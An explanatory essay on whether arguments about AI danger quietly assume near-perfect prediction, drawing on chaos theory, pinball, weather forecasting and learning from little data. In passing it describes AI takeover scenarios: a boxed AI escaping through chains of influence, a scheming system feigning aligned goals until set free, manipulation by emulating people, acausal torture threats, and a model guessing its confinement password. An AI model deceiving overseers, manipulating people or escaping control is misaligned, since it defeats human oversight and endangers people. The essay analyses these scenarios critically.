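# Near-Perfect Prediction as a Hidden Premise in Arguments About AI Risk

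## What the arguments have in common

Near-perfect prediction means foreseeing what a particular person, machine or society will do, in detail and with almost no error. Several arguments that advanced AI is dangerous seem to assume that a superintelligence could do this. A superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work but still obeys physical law. People who make these arguments rarely state the assumption, and some would deny holding it. Their critics often reply as if the arguments depended entirely on it.

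The assumption is clearest in a story from *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson wrote for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. An AI confined to a box can only talk to the person in front of it. It makes a remark that leads that person to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they see. This starts a sequence of events that no human could understand, ending in nanofactories (hypothetical factories that build things at the scale of molecules) with the power to kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to know before it speaks how the tone will change, how the second person will react, and so on for every later step. Heninger and Johnson think chaos theory makes the story ridiculous, because at some step the outcome will depend on something no intelligence could predict.

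They then admit in a footnote that they have never found the story in writing and are relying on "oral tradition in a community that doesn't value oral tradition". They also grant that few people's worries about AI depend on the story.

The premise is hard to examine because the story has no written source, and so no author to ask how much foresight the AI was supposed to have, or whether it could have corrected its course after the first remark. Refuting the story might not refute a view that anyone holds. Similar stories do circulate, though. Astral Codex Ten (2025), the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes writing in which AIs escape their data centres across air gaps and build nanomachines from simple components. It also gives the usual defence of such writing, which is that a chimp up a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders or helicopters.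 This defence gives a reason to think that humans could not foresee what the AI does. The boxed-AI story also requires the AI to foresee what humans do, and the defence does not support that, since people could invent the helicopter without forecasting the chimp's every movement.

People who state the premise outright tend to do so in passing. In a comment on an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader who is worried about AI relies on the premise, writing that a sufficiently intelligent AI would create "a perfect simulation of whatever complex system you can think of", given enough computing resources. Another commenter has the same worry but doesn't need the premise, and thinks an AI whose predictions fell far short of perfect could still wipe out humanity.

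A similar slip occurs in more careful writing. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) starts from the common belief that there is ample headroom above humans, meaning a large gap between human performance at a task and the best physically possible performance. It then argues that a superintelligence could not know everything. A reader on the forum LessWrong seems right to have objected that these are separate claims, both of which he accepted.

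### Where prediction enters

Four arguments are under test here, and prediction does a different job in each.

Acausal reasoning is choosing an act because of what it implies about agents who predict or resemble you, without causal contact with them. In its most alarming application, an AI says it has simulated many copies of you in your exact situation and will torture them unless you obey. You obey because you cannot tell whether you are a copy. AI Impacts points out that the threat depends on copies so good that you could not know which one was the original, and that a bargain made without contact depends on each side predicting that the other will keep it.

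The argument about manipulation is that a superintelligence could talk people into almost anything. One proposed method is to emulate the target, try a range of messages on the emulation, and send the real person whichever one worked best. The emulation's responses serve as predictions of how the person will respond.

One worry is that an AI might deceive its overseers by behaving well until it can safely pursue other goals, which people in the field call scheming. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its developers wanted so that they will set it free. Such a system has to judge what its overseers will check and when they have stopped looking.

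Rapid takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as arguing that it is possible. Because experiments take time, an AI that invents decisive technology in weeks (the nanofactory plan is the standard example) must predict much of what the experiments would show before anyone runs them.

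### Four levels of demand

The claim that an argument "needs prediction" is too vague to test, because an argument might require four different things of a forecaster. Suppose a friend eats out every Friday at one of five restaurants.

The most demanding requirement is to predict the *exact course of a particular system*. Predicting one person exactly soon requires predicting everyone that person meets. On Thursday, you would have to know that your friend will walk to the Thai place on Friday, see the queue at ten to eight, give up, and cross the road to the pizzeria. That requires predicting the queue, and so the plans of a few dozen strangers.

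A forecaster might instead have only *correct probabilities*, such as 50% for the Thai place, 20% for the pizzeria, and 10% for each of the others. Over a year of Fridays, your friend would pick each restaurant about as often as predicted, but the forecaster couldn't tell you which one your friend will pick this Friday. This is statistical prediction, and it can be more or less informative. Someone who knew that your friend had eaten Thai food for lunch could give different odds that are also correct and more useful tonight.

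Another category is *forecasts better than an opponent's*. Suppose you and a colleague bet each week on where your friend will go to eat. He always picks the pizzeria, because your friend once praised it, and is right one week in five. You pick the Thai place and are right half the time. You are often wrong, but you still win money from him. Your edge depends on the difference between your accuracy and his, so it would vanish if he started betting on the Thai place too, even though your forecasts would be as good as before.

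The weakest predictive power an argument can require is *a correlation slightly better than chance*. If you guess blindly which of five restaurants a friend will choose, you will be right 20% of the time. If you and your friend grew up on the same food, your own craving might match your friend's choice 22% of the time. The extra two percentage points are useless for arranging to meet. But if a right guess won a million dollars, they would be worth twenty thousand dollars on average, so paying a thousand dollars to follow your craving instead of guessing blindly would be worthwhile. Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a predictor and two boxes, relies on the same arithmetic.

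The strong form of an argument requires near-perfect prediction, meaning prediction of the exact course of events. The weak form requires only a modest predictive edge, or none. The boxed-AI story has no recognisable weak form, because the AI's plan depends on foreseeing the chain of events. The manipulation argument clearly has one, since a salesman who knows which of two pitches works more often on people like you has an edge without emulating anyone. Much of the disagreement about AI and prediction comes from one side attacking a strong form while the other defends a weak one.

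### Laplace's intellect, and three ways to fall short of it

The idea that a sufficiently intelligent being could foresee the whole future is much older than computers. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all these data. To it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. His model was astronomy. People had once read comets as signs of divine anger, but Edmond Halley recognised that several recorded comets were the same comet and predicted when it would return. Laplace thought a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance. He considered probability relative partly to that ignorance and partly to what we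 know.

Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intellect he imagined, which could predict everything. Heninger and Johnson cite him because a superintelligence might come closer: if the world is as predictable as he suggested, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that regularity and excel at anything.

The intellect Laplace imagined must have the data, know them exactly, and be able to do the calculations. A real forecaster can fail at any of these separately.

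Exactness matters because small uncertainties about the starting state of a chaotic system grow exponentially. An uncertainty grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, the usual unit, so after ten Lyapunov times an error is some 22,000 times its original size. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about seven Lyapunov times. Eventually the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages, and the time until that happens is called the prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon for weather at about ten days. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023) puts it at about twelve bounces for a pinball whose position is uncertain by the width of an atom. This does not require the world to be random. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains, the same state of a chaotic model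 always leads to the same later history, and people who think chaos refutes determinism have confused determinism with predictability.

An intractable problem has a solution that a computer could reach in principle, but only with more computing time than anyone could have. Chess shows how intractability differs from chaos. The rules fit on a page, both players see the whole board, and there is no measurement error. But chess has something like 10^44 legal positions, and a machine that examined a billion billion of them every second would need around 10^18 years to examine them all. AI Impacts notes that the best chess machine has still been better than the best human since 1997, without having to solve the game.

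Missing data is the most ordinary of the three. Nobody measured the thing or wrote it down, or the record is too coarse. A LessWrong commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose the medical literature puts the chance that spinach causes some condition between 30% and 70%. A superintelligence that read every document and mined grocery receipts might narrow that to between 56% and 68%, but it would need to take new measurements to do better.

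These obstacles call for different remedies. More computing power makes an intractable problem such as chess more manageable, though often by less than one would hope, while better data will not solve it. Computing power does not help with a fact that left no trace. If a cousin rang your friend this afternoon and suggested sushi, no amount of thought about your friend's past Fridays will reveal the call. If the call did leave a trace, say in a calendar, a more capable predictor might recover it, so what counts as missing depends partly on who is looking. Against chaos, both computing power and data help, but large improvements in either extend the forecast only a little, as described above, and only until measurements reach the limit set by quantum uncertainty.

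Ganguly (2025) discusses both the prediction horizon set by chaos and a limit from logic, and treats them as independent. The logical limit is Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove every truth it can express. It matters less here because little in the four arguments depends on what a machine could formally prove.

The limits also affect the four levels of demand differently. Chaos prevents prediction of the exact course of events beyond the horizon, but often not of probabilities. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, but the odds are easy to look up. Heninger and Johnson caution that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so even correct probabilities are out of reach. When the aim is to beat an opponent, the effect of a limit depends on where it lies relative to both sides.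 If it stops everyone at the same point, greater intelligence gives no advantage, but if humans are still far below it, as they were in chess, it may never matter. Grace accordingly lists chaotic and intractable tasks among those with little headroom and competitive tasks among those with a lot, though in practice many tasks fall into both groups.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to holding that near-perfect prediction is attainable. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a good enough mind can often skip an experiment because earlier observations already contain the answer. They grant that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results.

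Heninger and Johnson are the main proponents of the view that chaos, limits on computation and missing data put near-perfect prediction out of reach. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, extends the point to markets and societies, which react to whoever tries to steer them.

*Hacking Pinball High Scores*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, and the post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* take the view that the dangers of AI never depended on near-perfect prediction, because an agent that cannot foresee something can still control it, avoid it or get around it by cheating.

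One can believe that near-perfect prediction is out of reach and also that the dangers do not depend on it. Heninger and Johnson partly take this view. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman claim that humans aided by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because extra intelligence helps less with long-range planning than with short-range work. Heninger and Johnson think this unlikely. They reply that humans are bad at many things that do not look inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

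## The case that a superintelligence could learn almost everything from little data

Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an essay in the middle, that the data people already have contains far more information than they get out of it. If so, missing data would matter less to a superintelligence.

### The alien message

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker. Once a second, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The timing looks regular only from Earth, so something has aimed the light at Earth. People read each change as a bit. The bits fall into groups of 32, and each run of 512 groups resembles the next, like neighbouring rows of a picture. The flickering stops after 256 rows, so one grid holds 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304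 bits. These take about seven weeks to arrive and would fill half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo.

Physicists and cryptographers have ten years to think before the next grid. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. In one surviving theory, the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. The second grid is consistent with small movements of those objects. The third gives information about accelerations and leads to a major revision of the laws, the fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected. By then, people have worked out much of the physics of another universe from less than four megabytes of data.

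Then it turns out that the humans are the AI. Slow and rather dim aliens are running Earth as a simulation, and what is a moment for them gives humanity a decade to think. (The humans later engineer their way out, which is an argument about technology more than about learning.)

Because the story is fiction, it can't show that such inference would succeed. Yudkowsky decided that the message would be clean and that the physicists would guess well. A commenter called Caledonian also objected that these humans didn't start from nothing, since each had a lifetime of rich experience before the first star flickered. Without that experience, there would have been no Einsteins to study the grids. The objection seems right, but it weakens the story less than Caledonian thought, because an AI that has read most of what people have written doesn't start from nothing either.

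The essay part is stronger than the story. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from finite data, but he objects when people assume that limit is close to what a clever person can infer. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect anyone.

### How much one bit can tell you

To say where the limit lies, Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of learning that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on the data. In the standard version, each hypothesis is a program that prints a stream of bits. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^-L, so making a program ten bits longer cuts its weight by a factor of about a thousand. As data arrive, you strike out every program whose output disagrees with them. If M(x) is the total weight of the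 programs whose output begins with the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 comes from the programs that print a 1 next:

P(next bit is 1) = M(x followed by 1) / M(x), up to a correction for programs that print nothing more.

Nobody can run this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print another bit. (Some of the simulated universes might also contain beings who try to influence the prediction, a worry related to acausal threats.) But the ideal is still useful as an upper bound for judging real learners.

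Yudkowsky's rule is that one more bit can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose hypotheses holding a share q of the probability predict a 0, and the rest predict a 1. You see a 0 with probability q, which rules out the other 1 − q, and a 1 with probability 1 − q, which rules out q. The expected loss is therefore 2q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of one half at q = ½. A surprising bit can remove much more than half, but such bits are rare enough that the average never exceeds half.

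Each ideal bit halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so twenty are enough to pick out one from a million equally likely ones. A grid contains four million bits. If the laws of a universe fit on a few pages, one picture contains far more bits than the bound requires for learning them.

It is only a ceiling, though, and Yudkowsky, who made the best-known case for learning from little data, qualifies it in two ways. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He also doesn't expect any mind to get near the ceiling. He doesn't trust himself to set limits on a superintelligence, but he would bet, "just not at very extreme odds", that even one will never come remotely close to using its data efficiently.

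### Three frames of a falling apple

In the most debated passage, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved spacetime, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's. He added that the AI might guess it from one frame, if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

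titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in 2023 with a long post about that passage. The post concedes quite a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle shift more than points near its edge, from which an AI could infer that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. Three frames could suggest acceleration. After that the returns shrink, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More raw data doesn't help if it repeats what you know, or if you took the picture with the lens cap on.

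According to titotal, too many theories fit the frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull on all objects equally, or objects might have some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation needs an object off screen that is about 10^25 times heavier than the apple, and the frames don't show whether its pull weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all.

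If two apples fall side by side, the video even seems to count against Newton, since they ought to attract each other and visibly don't. titotal works out how small the attraction is but drops a factor of ten, by using the force as if it were the acceleration. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10^-11 × 0.01) / 0.25 ≈ 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons.

Dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^-11 m/s². In ten seconds each moves ½at², or roughly 1.3 nanometres, compared with the post's figure of a tenth of a nanometre. (Alone in empty space they would meet after about thirty hours, not five days.) The corrected distance is still far too small for the webcam to detect. If the picture is a metre wide and 1,920 pixels across, a pixel covers half a millimetre, about 400,000 times the distance each apple moves. A gentle breeze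 pushes on an apple with several billion times the gravitational force between the two apples.

Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a balance that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal puts it, nobody conducts such an experiment by accident. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory was even harder to get. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (the post gives 38), and light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, a shift that astronomers could photograph only during an eclipse.

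Yudkowsky, however, wrote that the AI would have general relativity "under consideration", while titotal mostly attacks the stronger claim that it would *deduce* the theory. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it may be trivial. Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before it sees the first frame, so in that sense the frames of the apple add nothing. The claim is interesting only if the frames make general relativity probable enough for the AI to act on. An AI that gave the theory one chance in a thousand might sensibly design an experiment to test it, but would be foolish to build a machine that relied on it.

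A defender can also question titotal's argument that there is no reason to consider curved spacetime when simpler laws explain every frame. Solomonoff induction penalises a theory for the length of its program, not for how long the program takes to run (the computation needed to run known physics is a separate problem), and the program for general relativity may be short. Its field equations fit on one line, at least if the geometry they rely on is already defined.

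The program, however, has to produce the pixels as well as the laws. It must specify a planet, an apple, a camera, and where in the universe to look, which may take far more bits than the physics does. It is unclear whether the full program is shorter than one that simply draws falling apples, and nobody can compute the answer. To illustrate this, titotal asks readers to ponder a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravitation. A defender could answer that the people who made the graphics do live under general relativity, so even these pictures are weak evidence about it.

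titotal seems to have the stronger argument about the three frames. The AI would have a long list of possible laws and would need new measurements to shorten it. That doesn't refute the broader claim that people learn much less from their data than they could.

### What trained models learned from orbits and falling balls

Researchers have now tested real systems on versions of the apple problem with far more than three frames. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then gave it some further training on gravitational forces and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different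 nonsensical formulas. In one, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance didn't appear. The same search recovered Newton's law when they ran it on a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three chatbots from the first half of 2025. They gave the chatbots the forces at 10 of 450 points and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test was small and the chatbots are now old.

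The transformer had already been trained on 20 billion tokens, or units of data, so more data probably wouldn't have fixed the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced it to the assumptions built into the network. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins without building in the fact that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu's team used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and gave the network only the two most recent positions. Its internal activity then encoded the gravitational force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. When they gave it 100 positions, it instead encoded the shape of the ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

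The version with the ellipses made the better forecasts, so an AI can evidently predict very well without having found the underlying law. Such an AI would presumably fail when something happened that the ellipses didn't cover, such as a second star passing by. Limiting the network to two positions also gave it a large hint that motion depends on accelerations and no higher derivatives. In Yudkowsky's story, the physicists discover this for themselves from the third and fourth grids. Liu and colleagues also had to know what force was before they could look for it, since the network never writes out the law.

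The experiment closest to the apple example tested video generators (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025, *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*). Balls in the generated videos fell with an effective gravity of between 0.38 and 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² on Earth. A wrong time or distance scale could explain this error, so the team also tested scenes in which two balls fell from different heights. The ratio of the squared fall times should equal the ratio of the heights, whatever the time or distance scale. Most of the generators failed this test too, and larger versions did no better than smaller ones.

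Extra training on only 100 clips of a single falling ball then raised the acceleration in one generator's videos from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², and the improvement carried over to two balls and to slopes. These 2025 models were built to make video that looks right, so their failure is weak evidence about how much physics the footage contains. The quick improvement is more informative, because a hundred well-chosen clips achieved what a vast amount of ordinary video had not. This supports titotal's point that observations have to suit the question.

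A fairer test of Yudkowsky's claim would give a capable reasoner the evidence and withhold the theory. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose giving an AI everything people knew before some historical breakthrough and asking it to make the breakthrough. Keeping later knowledge out is hard. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks models trained on historical text for leaks by asking them about later events, and warns that even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account that slipped into the training data.

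People disagree about how such a test would turn out. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and that the bottleneck is inventing them. If he is right, reasoning faster from the same three frames would only lead to the wrong conclusions sooner.

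### How much data today's systems need

Yudkowsky's ceiling is far above human performance, but language models learn less from each word than children do. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that a young child is exposed to 10 million to 100 million words, while many current models are trained on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, which is ten thousand to a million times as many. By age 13, a child has still heard only 100 million to a billion words, according to *Once Upon a Time* (2025).

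Children apparently get better at learning words as they go, so the gap isn't just a matter of where each learner starts. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model to vocabulary reports on 1,841 children. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power κ. If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. When Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed around 1.

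The evidence is limited because it relies on parents' reports, comes from fitting curves rather than from an experiment, and uses language models of a small, old design (GPT-2). Other studies support the same conclusion, however. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), models learned some grammar from ten million words. On the rules for whom "him" or "himself" can refer to, they levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million words, whereas children reach 90% by the age of six. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on recordings of individual children's lives improved acceptably on grammar with more data, but lagged behind models trained on synthetic text in meaning and knowledge of the world.

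Word counts somewhat understate what children have to work with, because they also see and touch the things people talk about, and evolution has shaped their brains for learning. Still, children show that a physical system can learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words that current models use. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, since it means AI has room to improve. It also means that the success of today's models is poor evidence that AI can learn a lot from little data, because those models were trained on so much.

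### Laws and passwords

Much of the apple dispute doesn't matter for an AI that can read. titotal grants that no real AI would be nearly as constrained as one that had seen only two frames, and anyone with an internet connection can look up general relativity.

General laws are the easiest things to learn from little data. They are few and short, and they affect nearly everything an AI could observe, so almost any observation provides evidence about them. Particular facts can be harder to learn this way. One reader of *That Alien Message* doubted that an AI could work out human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since the same video might come from any number of alien species. Another reader listed what the video would reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the structure of the camera and the colours its makers see. That is a lot to learn from one video,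 but it would barely help the AI win an argument with the person who filmed it.

titotal ended the apple post by promising another on the limits of deduction, and that sequel contains a cleaner example. An employee at an AI company spends a week chatting with the company's newest model. The employee has also set the password, at most ten characters long, on the lock that keeps the model off the internet. Could the model work out the password from the chat log and get it right on the first guess?

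Suppose the employee's password is ten characters drawn at random from 26 letters and 10 digits. That allows 36^10 passwords, or about 3.7 × 10^15. Each character carries log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits, so the password carries about 52 bits. This is far less information than a week of conversation contains, and probably much less than it takes to write down the laws of physics. But the employee would have typed the same messages whatever the password was. The log is therefore equally likely under every password, and Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. Even a superintelligence's first guess has only one chance in 3.7 quadrillion of being right. Yudkowsky's own remark about uncorrelated bits implies the same thing.

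Most people don't choose passwords at random, so intelligence does help in guessing them. The model could learn which patterns people like from lists of leaked passwords, and it might infer the employee's native language or the name of a dog from the log. If this narrowed the possibilities to a million equally likely passwords, the model would still lack about 20 bits of information. A single guess would almost certainly fail, but the model would get in if it could make a million guesses.

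titotal then makes the problem look easier by letting the AI find a note which says that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. A stranger named that cat twenty years ago, before the family adopted it. The AI could try the most popular cat names, and would do much better than someone guessing blindly, but to be sure of the name it would have to ask somebody who knew the cat.

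## Chaos and how far ahead any mind could predict

More data would settle the cat's name, but against chaos it helps much less, and a short calculation shows how little.

Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state of a system to within a small error δ₀. If the system is chaotic, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(t/T),

where T is the Lyapunov time. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size Δ that the forecaster can't tolerate. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

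t = T × ln(Δ/δ₀).

T is a property of the system, so thinking harder doesn't change it. Better instruments reduce δ₀, but because δ₀ is inside a logarithm, cutting it by a factor of k adds only T × ln k to the horizon, however good the instruments already were. If your instruments are accurate to one part in a thousand, you need one part in a million to predict twice as far ahead, and one part in a trillion to predict four times as far. Heninger and Johnson point out that chaos also amplifies rounding errors, small mistakes in the equations and outside disturbances.

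The formula also shows why it isn't enough to know that a system is chaotic. AI Impacts suspects that the slow churning of the Earth's mantle is chaotic, but with a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years, which puts no limit on any forecast people care about. (Earthquakes are still hard to predict, partly because it is difficult to measure what is happening inside a fault.)

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. There is no friction or slope, and the ball never changes speed. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

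Imagine two parallel paths towards a disk, a tiny distance db apart. If a path is aimed a distance b to the side of the disk's centre, it hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The neighbouring path therefore hits at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the collision turns each path by 2θ, and the two paths now spread apart at an angle of 2dθ. By the time they have crossed a gap of at least L, the distance between them is at least

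2L dθ = (2L/R) × db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 db.

Each bounce multiplies the error by five or more. In twelve bounces, an error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 2.4 × 10^8, to at least 2.4 cm. If one path then hits the middle of a disk, the other misses the disk.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
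| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A millionth of the width of an atom | 20.5 |

The last row is a million times more precise than the one above it and gains fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger thinks that nobody could reach the last row even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That seems wrong for anything as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be defined. For an 80-gram ball placed to within an atom's width, the minimum uncertainty in speed is less than 10^-23 metres per second. If the ball takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, the best trade-off between uncertainty in position and in speed gives an error of about 6 × 10^-18 metres, which allows around 22 bounces. (The thermal motion of atoms in the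 ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction well before that.) Heninger's limit on precision is off by a factor of more than ten million, but correcting it adds only ten bounces.

Heninger also considers a full quantum calculation. It would give some probability of finding the ball almost anywhere on the board, and this statistical prediction would not help a player aim the next shot. Expert players score by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board.

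### Two weeks of weather

The atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula implies, because small forecast errors grow faster than large ones. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate of a two-week limit, roughly, on weather forecasting to 1966 work by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

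Edward Lorenz gave a deeper argument in 1969. An error about a gust of wind soon becomes an error about a thunderstorm, which more slowly becomes an error about a whole weather system. Suppose, for illustration, that the last doubling in width takes five days, and that each earlier doubling takes 63% as long as the one after it, which is the ratio in a standard theory of turbulence. The total time is then

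5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

In Lorenz's model, no forecast can extend beyond 13.5 days, however small the initial error. This differs from pinball, where better measurement always lets you predict a few more bounces, at least until quantum limits matter. It is less certain that the real atmosphere has such a limit, since Lorenz's result depends on how much energy the small motions carry.

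Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the idea with the European weather centre's own forecasting model. They ran it ten times from starting states that differed by a tenth of the current uncertainty. After fifteen simulated days, the runs had little more in common than random days from the same season. In one run that began on 24 December 2015, northern Europe was slightly mild and most of the United States was extremely cold. In reality, northern Europe had a severe cold spell and most of the United States was near normal.

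*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* estimated that starting data ten times better than forecasters had at the time would extend useful forecasts, then about ten days long, by at most five days. In the formula, gaining five days from a tenfold improvement implies a Lyapunov time of about 2.2 days. The experiment compared runs of the same model with each other, so the limit for the real atmosphere might differ. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) responds to the meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh, who questioned the method.

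Heninger and Johnson's ten-day limit therefore applied to the forecasts people could make in 2023, rather than to any possible mind. Thirty years earlier, the limit was seven days. They also wrote that simulations become useless after ten days, which is too strong. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from normal weather correlate at 0.6 or higher with the real ones. Forecasts that average many runs keep some skill for about 23 days.

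### What machine learning changed

Newer weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They match or beat the best physics-based models for up to ten days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). One earlier estimate was that learning to forecast from past weather would take 10^30 years of data, which is a reason to be cautious about declaring forecasts impossible. But the newer models have hardly changed how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), forecasts from Pangu-Weather, one of the best-known of these models, stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 9.3 days.

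Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting data until GraphCast's forecast fitted the weather that had actually followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such data. These changes reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33 days.

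Nobody can use this method to forecast, because it requires knowing how the weather turned out. In a chaotic system, later observations reveal the starting state unusually precisely. If you watch a pinball make twelve bounces, you can work out where it started to within about the width of an atom, since any other start would have sent it somewhere else. But Vonich and Hakim argued that if a model can follow the real weather for a month from some starting state, the atmosphere is probably predictable at least that far ahead on large scales.

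The argument works only if the adjustments corrected errors in the starting data, but they might instead have made up for faults in GraphCast. Starting from the adjusted data cut Pangu-Weather's error at four days by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight. That cut GraphCast's error over ten days by 76%, almost the same as the 79% from adjusting the data.

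Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting data only if it improved both models' forecasts. Under this rule, the gain GraphCast got from the new starting data alone fell from 79% to 31%. They now doubt their own reading of the 30-day result because they can't separate real corrections from overfitting, and that doubt seems right. The result leaves open whether the limit is longer than two weeks, and nobody yet knows how to find such good starting data without first seeing the weather being forecast.

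GraphCast may also be the wrong tool for testing Lorenz's argument. In physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no such rapid growth in the AI models they trained on weather data. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. These also had trouble reproducing the fast early growth, although the test used only one starting date.

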